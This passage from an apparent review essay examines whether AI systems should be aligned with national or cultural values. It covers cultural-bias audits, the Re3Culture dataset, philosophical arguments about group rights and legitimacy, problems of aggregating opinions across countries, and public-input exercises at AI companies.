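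The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and also large for India (+0.82). Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey figures (−0.43). The audit attributes this to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as deferential and group-minded.

However, the survey figures in this comparison are not reliable. The audit measures attitudes to women's careers with question 75 of the survey and attitudes to authority with question 71, but Wedgwood and colleagues, who used the same survey, list both as questions about trust in institutions. They also list the audit's "divorce" question under respect for authority and its "obedience" question under equality between men and women. The audit's numbers also look wrong for what they are supposed to measure, because they show Germans as more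 traditional than Nigerians about women's careers (2.09 against 2.40).

The figures also reach the ends of the scale, with Japan at exactly 5.00 on two of the five questions. The audit's stated method was to rescale national averages between the lowest and highest possible answers. Under that method, a score of 5.00 would require every Japanese respondent to give the same extreme answer. More likely, the audit set the ends of the scale at the most extreme national averages. If so, almost any advice to a Japanese user would count as too collectivist on those questions.

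The ratings of how individualist the advice was do not depend on the survey. Averaged over the prompts, they were about 3.9 for Nigerian users, 3.7 for Japanese users, 3.0 for Indian users and 4.2 for Americans. The advice to Indians was therefore balanced on the audit's own scale, and its gap of 0.82 comes entirely from the doubtful survey figure. The advice to Nigerians is a better reason for concern, because it was nearly as individualist as the advice to Americans. Human judges still need to confirm this, because the ratings came from two models whose scores correlated only moderately (.58) and which had access to each user's country.

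Judging by the ratings, a user's language also affects models differently. Jeripity Venkata found that when users named their country, writing in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice showed no reliable difference. Developers therefore cannot assume that translating a question will adapt the answer to local values.

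### Trivia and context

Other tests measure how well a model answers questions about a culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 of these tests and found that most of the prominent ones treat culture as either a set of facts about things like foods and holidays or a set of attitudes that a survey can measure. Bagheri Nezhad's review of more than 50 papers, *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), reports the criticism that such testing is "trivia-centered". A model can correctly locate Singapore's Merlion statue and still give no useful advice to a Singaporean arguing with her brother about who should look after their mother.

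Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, take this objection furthest. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same eyelid movement, and that only someone who knows the context can tell them apart. They think a model cannot be aligned with a culture in general, and can only give a reply that makes cultural sense to a particular user, given what she has asked and why. They would use ethnographic research and user feedback to test whether it does. Zhou and colleagues conclude, more practically, that much of this work should aim at localisation, or adapting a system to a particular setting, rather than at cultural understanding.

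Even if alignment exists only in single conversations, a developer still has to decide before release whether a model is good enough for millions of them. To decide, the developer needs a sample of realistic situations and evidence of how people in the community would handle them.

### Re3Culture

For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected such a sample, which they released in October as Re3Culture. They recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each. Eligibility depended not only on nationality but also on where people had lived and for how long, their main language, their family background and how they saw themselves. The researchers then sought a spread of ages, genders and regions (or, in Singapore, ethnic groups).

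Participants first filled in two standard questionnaires about abstract values. They then chose situations from a prepared pool, limited to those they rated as important in their culture, distinctive of it and true to life. For each situation, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote the response they thought right and listed responses to avoid. They did this once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expects. The result covers more than 6,000 questions about concrete situations.

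The questionnaires were a poor guide to those situations. If a woman's questionnaire puts conformity above self-direction, for example, one would expect her to rank them in the same order when deciding whether a son should take over the family shop. Across all such pairs of values, the questionnaires predicted the order correctly about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers used a language model to translate participants' chosen values into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any errors in translation would lower the measured accuracy.

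The ranking of values also changed with the subject. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions of law and social justice (0.20 against 0.15), but much less weight than self-direction in choices about their own lives (0.12 against 0.36). One of the questionnaires was a 21-question version of the one Wightman and colleagues analysed separately. A model could match a population's answers to this shorter version perfectly and still give advice that most of the population would reject.

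### What people's preferences reveal

Developers often train models on people's choices between two replies, and could collect such choices country by country. Yao and colleagues studied an existing collection of conversations about values and controversial topics in which people had explained their choices. Only 11 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 56 per cent mentioned helpfulness and 30 per cent accuracy. People may not always say when values influence them, but the share mentioning values did not rise steadily as the two replies' values grew further apart. A model trained on Korean preferences might therefore learn mostly what Koreans find clear and useful.

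Even people who agree on an answer can hold different values. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean thought published information should be accurate, while the Chinese participant thought falsehoods threaten public order. They would probably disagree about a true report that caused a panic, and a model trained only on their answers could not learn this.

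### Simulated members of a culture

Surveying people is slow and expensive, so some developers have a language model play members of a culture and use its output as training data. Yao and colleagues compared such simulations with their human participants. The model's answers were closer to the participants' when it was given a nationality, age and gender to play, but those of random samples of real participants were closer still. The simulated people also differed less from one another than the real ones did.

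This loss of variety matters because the real differences within communities were large. On the values questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within a community was 0.31, almost as large as the average gap of 0.35 between communities. The simulations were generally closer to adults under 45 than to older people, and in Singapore they were closer to the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to smaller ones such as Eurasians.

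In nearly every case, the simulations also matched what participants thought their community expected more closely than they matched participants' own views. Perceived expectations and personal views can differ a great deal, as they did for the Saudi husbands who underestimated how many other men supported women working outside the home. A model trained on simulated Saudis might give the same underestimate to husbands who ask it for advice.

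## What are the arguments for and against making nations or cultures the unit of alignment?

Researchers seldom explain why they chose a nation or culture as their target. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. The papers often left the target population vague and rarely gave a theoretical reason for their choices. To justify choosing a nation or culture, researchers could appeal to at least four things, namely the judgement of organised groups, the rights of peoples, the usefulness of culture as evidence and the authority of governments.

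Suppose Elena asks a chatbot whether she should leave her husband. He is not violent, but she has been unhappy for years, and they have two children. Divorce is legal in her country, but 70 per cent of its people think unhappy couples with children should stay together. A model that gave her nation's most common answer would advise her to stay. A model that reproduced the spread of opinion would tell seven in ten women like her to stay and three in ten to leave, so Elena's advice would depend on chance.

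### Respect for a group's own judgement

Some organised groups are moral agents that reach judgements about right and wrong through their own procedures. We normally respect moral agents' considered judgements, so perhaps an AI system should follow such a group's judgements when dealing with the group's members.

This argument works only if groups are moral agents, so at most it covers states, churches and other organised bodies. It does not cover the 70 per cent in Elena's country, who gave similar answers to a survey but never reached a judgement together and have no shared procedure for reconsidering their answers.

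Philosophers also disagree about how much respect an organised group deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* reports that Peter French thought companies had whatever rights members of the moral community normally have, whereas List and Pettit would give groups only rights that benefit individuals.

The best objection is that respecting a judgement is different from adopting it. If Elena's church teaches that marriage is for life, a chatbot can respect that teaching by accurately describing it and the reasons for it, without telling her to obey it. A defender can reply that members of a church have accepted its authority. That is a good reason for an assistant run by the church to give the church's answer, if users know who runs it. But Elena asked a general-purpose chatbot, and belonging to a church does not show that she wants the church to make this decision for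 her.

### Rights to self-determination and survival

A people may have claims on outsiders even if it has no mind of its own. Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, base such claims on the value of "encompassing groups", large groups such as nations and some religious communities whose culture shapes many important parts of life, from careers to family relations. Members recognise one another, belong without having to achieve anything, and see membership as important to who they are. If others persecute or despise the group, its members lose opportunities and self-respect.

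Margalit and Raz accept that a group's interests can differ from those of its members. An American moon landing might raise the world's admiration for the United States without making Americans better off. But they hold that a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals, so their argument does not require groups to be agents or have moral status of their own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how people can hold a right together without forming an agent. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways may not be enough to oblige a city to build them, but the combined interest of all its pedestrians may be. The pedestrians then hold the right jointly, rather than the group holding it as a single entity.

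Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. People have a strong interest in the health of the culture they live in.
2. A foreign model that gives millions of them advice typical of another culture could weaken their own.
3. When outsiders threaten such an interest, the people who share it are together entitled to protection.

If cultures are the unit of alignment, models should follow a culture's values when they talk to its members. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, argues that individual human rights are not enough to protect national minorities from injustice. For example, a state could encourage so many people from the majority to settle in a minority's homeland that the minority lost every local vote. This need not violate anyone's right to move or to vote. Similarly, a language or custom could die out through millions of conversations with chatbots,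 none of which wronged anyone.

The main objection is that aligning AI with a group can harm members who disagree with it. If Elena's compatriots are entitled to chatbots that uphold their view of marriage, she is worse off if she disagrees. Philosophers call this the problem of minorities within minorities, although the people at risk may be a majority of the group, as women sometimes are. Giving a group power over its members often strengthens a conservative elite, and people who find a culture oppressive cannot leave it as easily as they could leave a club.

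In reply, Kymlicka supports rights that protect a group from outsiders but is reluctant to allow rights that restrict its own members. Developers could follow this distinction by making models work well in minority languages, learning local customs and not treating those customs as backward. They would not hide options from Elena to keep a custom alive. Margalit and Raz also hold that a people has a right to form a state only if the new state is likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights, and they mention cultures that oppress women as a reason for caution.

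Independence also differs from leaving a marriage. A territory either becomes a separate state or it does not, so its residents need to decide collectively, whereas Elena can leave her husband even if her neighbour stays with hers.

A defender might answer that lifelong marriage is hard to sustain as a shared practice if everyone's chatbot encourages unhappy spouses to leave. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume has discussed goods of this kind, such as a team game or a common language, which people can enjoy only if others do too. She argues that groups can have rights to these goods, but only against outsiders. A right to force reluctant members to take part would burden them too much, and some of the goods would lose their value if people took part unwillingly. The defender's reply therefore gives developers a reason not to push Elena towards divorce, but no reason to push her towards staying.

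In *The Law of Peoples*, John Rawls (1993) asks what principles representatives of different peoples would agree on, and concludes that these principles would protect the sovereignty of any people that honours a limited set of human rights. In his later book of the same title, a people has a common government, common sympathies and a moral nature. Peoples are the actors in international society, as citizens are in domestic society. Rawls's view therefore comes closer to requiring group agents than Margalit and Raz's does, and it fits a people with its own state better than a stateless people such as the Kurds.

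Rawls includes "decent hierarchical peoples", which are not liberal, because he thinks liberals should tolerate them. According to the philosopher Catherine Audard, some critics think he tolerates too many limits on human rights, while cultural relativists think he extends a liberal idea of justice to people who may not accept it. Rawls distinguishes between how peoples treat one another and how they treat their own members. His principles concern when liberal governments should leave other peoples alone, so they do not cover how a chatbot should answer a member of one of those peoples who asks it for help.

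### Culture as evidence about the user

Before advising Elena, a sensible friend would want to know whether her parents would take her in, which parent usually keeps the children and how landlords treat divorced women. If Elena mentions only where she lives, her culture is useful evidence about all three.

Yao and colleagues, who built the Re3Culture dataset, call cultural communities a "necessary intermediate unit" between one standard for everyone and a separate profile for each user. They argue that learning each user's values takes a lot of data, and that an individual's preferences cannot settle how to behave in a social situation, such as refusing an uncle's request, because the result also depends on what other people expect. They assume that good advice depends on these expectations and that culture helps to predict them, but neither assumption requires a group mind.

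Kazeev and Phan (2026) oppose national targets but accept part of the case for them. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, they point out that if someone asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a country, the model has to assume some legal system. The user's location or language is a better guide than defaulting to American law, although asking the user is best.

It is a mistake to treat evidence about a user as a standard for advising her. Yao and colleagues define cultural value alignment as matching the distribution of judgements in a community, which goes further than their premises justify. The disapproval of Elena's parents is a drawback for her to weigh, but it does not follow that the chatbot should disapprove too. Similarly, a doctor who knows that most of her patients smoke should use this in diagnosis, but should not conclude that smoking is healthy.

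Yao and colleagues could reply that an answer is sometimes right only because people expect it. If a guest asks how much money to put in a wedding envelope, there is no standard beyond local custom, so people's expectations are both the evidence for the right answer and what makes it right. This seems correct for etiquette, where a guest who brings the wrong amount has misunderstood a custom. But someone who thinks that Elena should leave has not made that kind of mistake.

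Culture is also weak evidence about individuals. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of a community's values shifted when they included only some of its demographic groups. A model can start from a guess based on culture, but should drop it as soon as Elena says something about herself that contradicts it. Otherwise, its mistakes will mostly affect people who differ from those around them, who may also have the fewest other people to ask.

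### The authority of governments

Legitimate governments may regulate products sold in their territory, including chatbots, so it seems that developers should obey the rules of the country where someone uses the chatbot. This argument assumes a state organised well enough to make and enforce laws. It doesn't require the state to have a mind, because the state's authority comes from how it gains and uses power.

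The argument works well for ordinary regulation. Elena's government could require chatbots to describe divorce law accurately and keep what she tells them private. But suppose the government took power in a coup and orders chatbots to say that divorce always ruins children's lives. It has no mandate from its citizens, so the order gives a chatbot no reason to think the citizens believe the claim, let alone that it is true.

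An unelected government's rules can still deserve obedience because of what they require, even if the fact that this government issued them gives people little extra reason to obey. If such a government sets the maximum dose of a medicine or makes everyone drive on the right, people have good reason to comply, because they need some common rule and this one is reasonable.

Some philosophers think that consulting the population can give a government authority even without elections. Rawls includes decent hierarchical peoples, which consult their members, in his society of peoples. But he excludes "benevolent absolutisms", which respect most human rights but give their people no meaningful part in political decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) makes the related point that governing a territory cannot by itself give someone the right to decide how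 people there use AI.

Elected governments can also order chatbots to mislead people. A majority vote gives people more reason to obey a law, but it does not make a false statement about children true. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a model to leave something out from laws that require it to assert something false. An example of the first is the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about themselves removed. They think developers should follow such laws as narrowly as they can and disclose that they are doing so. If a law compels false statements, the model should decline to discuss the subject. If the law also forbids the model to decline, the developer must obey or leave the country.

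This distinction is useful but is not a very good guide to harm. If Elena's husband did beat her, leaving out the number of a women's shelter could hurt her more than a false sentence about divorce. The provider's leaving the country could also hurt her, because she may then have only local chatbots that follow the order without telling her.

### What a population values and what is right

In 1986, 63.5 per cent of Irish voters rejected a proposal to allow divorce. In 1995, 50.3 per cent accepted one, by about 9,000 votes out of 1.6 million. The votes were about the law, not any particular marriage. But if the majority's opinion determined whether an unhappy wife should leave her husband, the right advice to her could have changed between the two votes even if nothing in her marriage had.

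Gabriel argues that people's beliefs and choices cannot settle what an AI system should do, because people can be mistaken. He also describes two problems with following preferences. First, people have preferences about how others should live, such as the 70 per cent who want couples like Elena and her husband to stay together, and counting these automatically can restrict others' freedom. Second, people adapt to misfortune, as the economist Amartya Sen has emphasised. Someone with few opportunities may stop wanting what she does not expect to get. If Elena said she was content, this could be because she had never thought a better life was possible. That second problem affects models aligned with individuals as well as those aligned with nations.

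A moral relativist can argue that right and wrong are only what a community accepts, so there is no gap between what it accepts and what is right. But then anyone who campaigns against a common practice is wrong until she has persuaded most people, and it is unclear what is right for someone who belongs to two communities that disagree.

Gabriel gives a better reason to follow a community's moral beliefs, one that holds whether or not moral facts exist. Shared beliefs about right and wrong help people cooperate and keep their relationships stable, and aligning a model with them would often stop it from helping malicious users. The strength of this reason depends on how much the beliefs benefit the people who live by them. A rule against breaking promises helps almost everyone who lives under it, but a rule that keeps Elena in an unhappy marriage may help others at her expense.

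### Aspirations instead of preferences

In a June 2026 paper, Kazeev and Phan argue against aligning AI with the preferences people reveal in surveys and in ratings of chatbots' replies, because these preferences help maintain problems that the same people want to escape. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of the people surveyed said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Tolerating bribes may be sensible where honest people lose out, but a chatbot that helped everyone arrange them would make corruption harder to end.

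Some of their evidence shows how people think their society works, rather than what they value. For example, they report that about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting a job through personal connections is common, and that 68 per cent of Europeans think bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Someone who hates corruption could agree with either statement.

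Instead of preferences, Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that no culture's values may override. A model should aim to be competent, meaning that it helps users get good results, and should be accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. They then divide cultural differences into three tiers:

- Models should adapt to surface differences, such as language, date formats and manners.
- They should also adapt to legitimate disagreements, such as how to balance family duty against independence, by presenting the range of reasonable views.
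- They should not adapt to values that violate the floor, such as the acceptance of bribery.

Elena's question belongs in the middle tier. The chatbot should not flatter her or misreport the evidence on how divorce affects children. But it can discuss her duties to her family if she cares about them, and show her why reasonable people would advise her differently.

The floor seems too low for some of the cases that worry Kazeev and Phan. They say it keeps AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. But by their own figures, parents may legally hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. A chatbot there could describe the law accurately and honestly and then tell a father how to use beatings to make his son obey. Kazeev and Phan might answer that this advice is incompetent because beatings harm children. Yet they also hold that results should be measured by the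 user's goal, and the father's goal is obedience. To rule out the advice, they need a further moral premise, that the child's interests count whatever his father wants.

Relativists object that the floor is itself a product of Western thought since the Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence they give comes from within a tradition, but reply that the origin of the standards doesn't matter, because facts determine whether a statement is accurate and results determine whether advice is competent, whatever the population prefers. They think views on gender roles have no comparable external test, so anyone who wants a model to follow a population's views on them can only add up opinions.

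This is a good reply about accuracy, but it is less convincing about how much honesty should matter compared with other values. In some families, relatives ask a doctor not to tell a dying patient the diagnosis because they think the news would be cruel. They may agree completely with the doctor about the facts and about what would count as lying, but disagree about whether kindness can justify it. Kazeev and Phan would let a model choose what to emphasise and when to reveal it, but not tell the patient something false. That may be the right rule, but it is a moral judgement, which no external benchmark settles.

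### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people will continue to disagree about morality. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they probably could not persuade everyone else, so building it into powerful technology would impose it on people who don't accept it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that free and equal people could accept as a fair way to govern AI while keeping their different religions and philosophies.

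One possibility is to align AI with the principles of justice that each society already endorses. Gabriel finds this appealing but gives three reasons why it is not enough. Some widely supported practices are oppressive. Societies with decent but different principles may still come into conflict. And AI may be hard to divide along national lines, much as the internet has common protocols despite governments' efforts to control it locally.

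Gabriel's main candidate for a broader agreement is human rights. People can support them for different reasons, such as believing that life is sacred or that rights reduce suffering, and scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But agreement on general terms can hide disagreement about what they mean. A review of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI found that they converged on five principles, including fairness, but differed on what those principles meant. Many of the sets came from companies, and people in Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

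Human rights also leave many questions open. The Universal Declaration gives spouses equal rights during marriage and when it ends, and entitles the family to protection. A chatbot that told only wives to put up with unhappiness would conflict with the first principle, but neither principle settles whether Elena should leave.

One could use national or cultural values to answer the questions that human rights leave open. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) arranges values in levels, with universal values constraining those of nations, cultures and industries, which in turn constrain those of organisations. The scheme leaves out individuals' values. On a question like Elena's, where universal values permit either answer, an AI following the scheme would next apply the majority's view of marriage and would not consider her own.

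Gabriel's other approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance. We imagine people choosing principles for AI without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society, so that nobody can favour themselves. In Nautilus, a team of philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers describes testing the idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose whether an AI assistant in a game should help the worst-placed player or maximise the group's total. Those who did not yet know their own position more often chose to help the worst-placed player. This suggests ordinary people can reason this way, although dividing the gains in a game is easier than resolving a disagreement about marriage.

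Behind the veil, you would not know whether you would be Elena, her husband, one of their children or a neighbour who believes that marriage is for life. You would probably not want chatbots to enforce the majority's view, since you might be the person it traps, or to treat lifelong marriage as foolish, since you might be someone who has built her life around it. You would probably choose a chatbot that asks Elena what matters to her, tells her the truth about her options and how people around her may react, reminds her of her children's interests and leaves the decision to her. She might then stay because of her community's values, but only if she shared them.

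Relativists can object that the veil assumes people are free and equal, which not every culture accepts. Gabriel's approach does rest on that assumption and would not persuade someone who thinks wives should obey their husbands. But relativists who want outsiders to treat all cultures as equals also rely on a principle of equality. They would have to explain why it applies to cultures but not to the people in them.

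## What changes when values are combined country by country?

Developers cannot leave every choice about a chatbot to its users, because it needs default behaviour for people it has no information about. If a company publishes one set of rules and wants them to reflect the values of people in many countries, it has to combine those values, and the way it groups people can reverse the result.

Suppose the question is whether a chatbot should write jokes about religion, and three countries have 100 people each.

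| Country | In favour | Against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 49 | Yes |
| B | 51 | 49 | Yes |
| C | 10 | 90 | No |
| All three | 112 | 188 | No |

If each country has one vote, the answer is yes by two to one. If each person has one vote, the answer is no, because only 112 of the 300 people (37 per cent) are in favour. The counts differ because a country's single vote doesn't reflect the size of its majority, so a margin of two people in A counts as much as a margin of 80 in C. As in the discursive dilemma, the procedure produces the conflict even though no voter is inconsistent, but here the conflict can arise with a single question.

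The result also depends on where the boundaries are drawn. If we divided the same 300 people into three groups at random, each group would have about 37 supporters, and all three would almost certainly say no.

Political scientists call this reversal the referendum paradox. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, cite the American presidential election of 2000, when George W. Bush won the electoral college although Al Gore received about half a million more votes. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, put the probability of a reversal at 12.5 per cent for three large districts of equal size, assuming that support in each district is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. The districts then split two to one in three quarters of cases, and in a sixth of those the outvoted district has a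 larger margin than the other two combined (3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8). Real support does not follow this assumption exactly, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### Countries of unequal size

When countries differ in population size, a developer also has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose A has 400 people, B has 900 and C has 1,600. In A and B, 60 per cent of people are in favour, and in C 30 per cent are.

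| Method of counting | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per country | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Each country weighted by the square root of its population | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Each country weighted by its population | 1,300 | 1,600 | No |
| One vote per person | 1,260 | 1,640 | No |

Weighting countries by population gives the same answer as counting people in this case, but it would not have in the first example, where the three countries had equal populations.

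The square-root rule, which comes from the British scientist Lionel Penrose, gives each country a weight proportional to the square root of its population. If people vote independently, as if by tossing coins, this makes everyone's influence on the final result equal, because the chance that one person's vote decides her country's answer shrinks in proportion to the square root of the population. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, reach the same rule if all voters' preferences come independently from one common distribution. But they find that weights should be proportional to population itself once opinion is polarised along national lines. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, look instead for the weights that keep a council's decisions closest to a referendum of the whole population, and find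 that these also depend on how strongly voters influence one another.

On most moral questions, real countries look more like the polarised case. The share of people saying yes to a question about sex or religion often differs between countries by tens of percentage points, even though most of the variation between individuals is within countries. If a million people answered by tossing coins, the share saying yes would nearly always be within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. So if the aim is to give people equal influence, countries should be weighted roughly in proportion to their populations.

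The best argument for giving each country one vote is that states are equals, as they are in the United Nations General Assembly. But there, a government casts the state's vote and can explain and defend it, whereas the 51 people in A who favour the jokes have only answered a survey.

Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight the European Social Survey by population because they did not want large countries to drive their results. This makes sense in a study of which people language models resemble. But a developer who set a common European default the same way would give a respondent from Iceland as much weight as one from Germany, although the German respondent represents far more people.

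### The mean, the majority and the whole distribution

Even within one country, a developer has to choose which feature of people's answers to copy. Suppose half of the population answers 1 (never) when asked whether divorce can be justified, and the other half answers 10 (always). The mean is 5.5, which nobody chose. Whether 5.5 is a good target depends on how we score the model:

- If we count exact matches, 5.5 is the worst choice. It matches nobody, while 1 or 10 would match half the population.
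- If we measure the average distance from people's answers, every answer from 1 to 10 does equally well, because the average is always 4.5.
- If we square the distances, 5.5 is the best choice, with an average of 20.25 compared with 40.5 for an answer of 1 or 10.

A developer who chooses a score therefore partly chooses whose answer the model will give.

A mean is useful for some quantities. If most wedding guests give between 80 and 120 dollars, a chatbot can sensibly suggest about 100. But Elena is deciding whether to leave her husband, and there is no option halfway between leaving and staying, so a model aiming at the mean could only give her a vague reply.

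Using the majority answer gives the model a definite response, but that response is the same whether 51 or 99 per cent agreed. The same loss of information reversed the result in the first example. When there are three or more options, there may be no majority.

A model cannot reproduce a whole distribution of opinions in one piece of advice. Unless it picks an answer at random, it can at most tell Elena that about seven in ten people in her country think unhappy couples with children should stay together. That is accurate and may be useful, but it describes other people's views and does not answer her question.

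Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on how models should handle disagreement. Their example is a model asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under *distributional* pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people do. Under *steerable* pluralism, it follows a perspective that someone specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. Under *Overton* pluralism, it presents the range of views that people actually support. A model can do this in a single reply by setting out the main views, though someone has to decide how many supporters a view needs to be included.

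Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that stated both an aim and a human population to compare the model with. Some had more than one combination of the two, making 38 combinations in all. Countries or regions were the most common comparison, used in 17 of the 38, but none of the work on presenting a range of views used them.

They also show that a model can match a country's overall distribution of opinion while being wrong about the groups within it. Suppose a country has equal numbers of townspeople and villagers, and 80 per cent of townspeople but only 20 per cent of villagers want more car-free streets. A model that predicted the reverse would still get the national figure of 50 per cent right.

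Training can bring a model's answers closer to a population's distribution of answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the share of people who gave each answer in American opinion polls. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance reflects how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. But the side effects were hard to predict. A model trained on survey answers from the quiz show *Family Feud* became less creative at other tasks. Matching the shares is the goal in Jo's main uses for such models, which are simulating surveys and forecasting votes, but it is not the goal in giving advice.

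### Individuals and smaller communities

Aligning a model with each user avoids the counting problem because nobody is outvoted. The chatbot can ask Elena what matters to her, but it must collect personal information to do this, and it may mistake a passing impulse for a value. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a person's choices look the same whether she puts her career first out of ambition or under pressure from others. Individual alignment also cannot settle what a chatbot should do when its users want incompatible things, for example if Elena and her husband ask it to help them agree on who keeps the house.

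Values can also be combined within smaller communities, as a compromise between the nation and the individual. *DVMap* (2026) used entropy to measure how evenly Americans' answers to the World Values Survey were spread. Entropy was above 1.0 on nearly half of the questions, and an entropy of 1.0 is roughly the spread of an even split among 2.7 answers. Religion, income or occupation predicted people's answers much better than country did for some kinds of value.

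But dividing a survey's respondents into smaller groups leaves fewer people in each. If 1,000 people divide into 100 groups by religion, income and occupation, each group has ten members on average. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the share saying yes is about 16 percentage points for a group of ten, compared with 1.6 for the whole sample. People also belong to several groups at once, so a developer has to decide whether Elena counts as a Catholic, a nurse or a villager. And a group average would hide any dissenters within the group, just as a national average does.

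### Common principles

A developer could instead look for principles that people accept despite their different opinions, but it is difficult to make these specific enough to use. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a model that is told to be helpful and then asked for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the instruction to be helpful does not specify which it should do. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that include why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values.

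Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. It has three steps:

1. A language model interviews each participant about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what she would pay attention to in choosing a good reply. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to mention the girl's chance to talk to mentors with more experience of life.
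2. Participants compare values in pairs and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other in that situation would become wiser.
3. An algorithm combines these judgements into a network and picks out the values that people consider wisest for each situation.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging, because a vote on abortion itself would probably have left many feeling defeated. But a process can seem fair and still give poor advice, and an interviewer that helps people put their values into words can also influence what they say. The third step still has to combine people's judgements, so anyone running a worldwide version would need to decide how much each country counts. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models of value have few implementations so far,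 and leave open whether this method would work in larger and more diverse populations.

### Training models to negotiate

Another approach is to train models to work through disagreements. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a language model discussed 1,100 invented dilemmas. The copies argued for opposing sides, drawn from 25 pairs such as cutting costs and improving quality, and had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. Another model judged whether they had agreed and scored the final plan on how much it would increase people's knowledge, power, vitality and concern for one another. A failure to agree scored zero. Training then reinforced the behaviour that led to high-scoring plans.

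During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A judging model preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons, and to those of a model trained on the same values without negotiation in 68 to 73 per cent.

Faster agreement may reflect premature compromise, as Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring encourages this by giving no credit for refusing to compromise, even when the refusal is justified. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. The trained model recommends persuading the client to tell the authorities. The judge preferred this to the original model's plan for an anonymous disclosure, but the recommendation doesn't address the hard part of the dilemma,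 which is what the therapist should do if the client refuses.

No people took part, so the agreements have no authority over anyone. The method could still produce a useful mediator between real people, who would make the final decision, as Anantaprayoon and colleagues recommend. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and describes a public platform where AI agents start from people's views and deliberate on their behalf. Edelman and colleagues object that such representatives lack accountability when they extrapolate from people's past preferences. An agent can only guess whether taking part in the discussion would have changed the person's mind.

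### Public input at AI companies

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

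The participants never read the rules, so the 80 per cent doesn't show that they approved of them. The figure also depends on how the ranking model interpreted the rules, and OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population, and all the participants could read English. The sample therefore didn't give every country, or every person, an equal say. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested and rejected or postponed others after an internal review. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

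In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers published about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 requests. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is to include the Islamic context, and another is to avoid religious commentary. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request, and drops both of these. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

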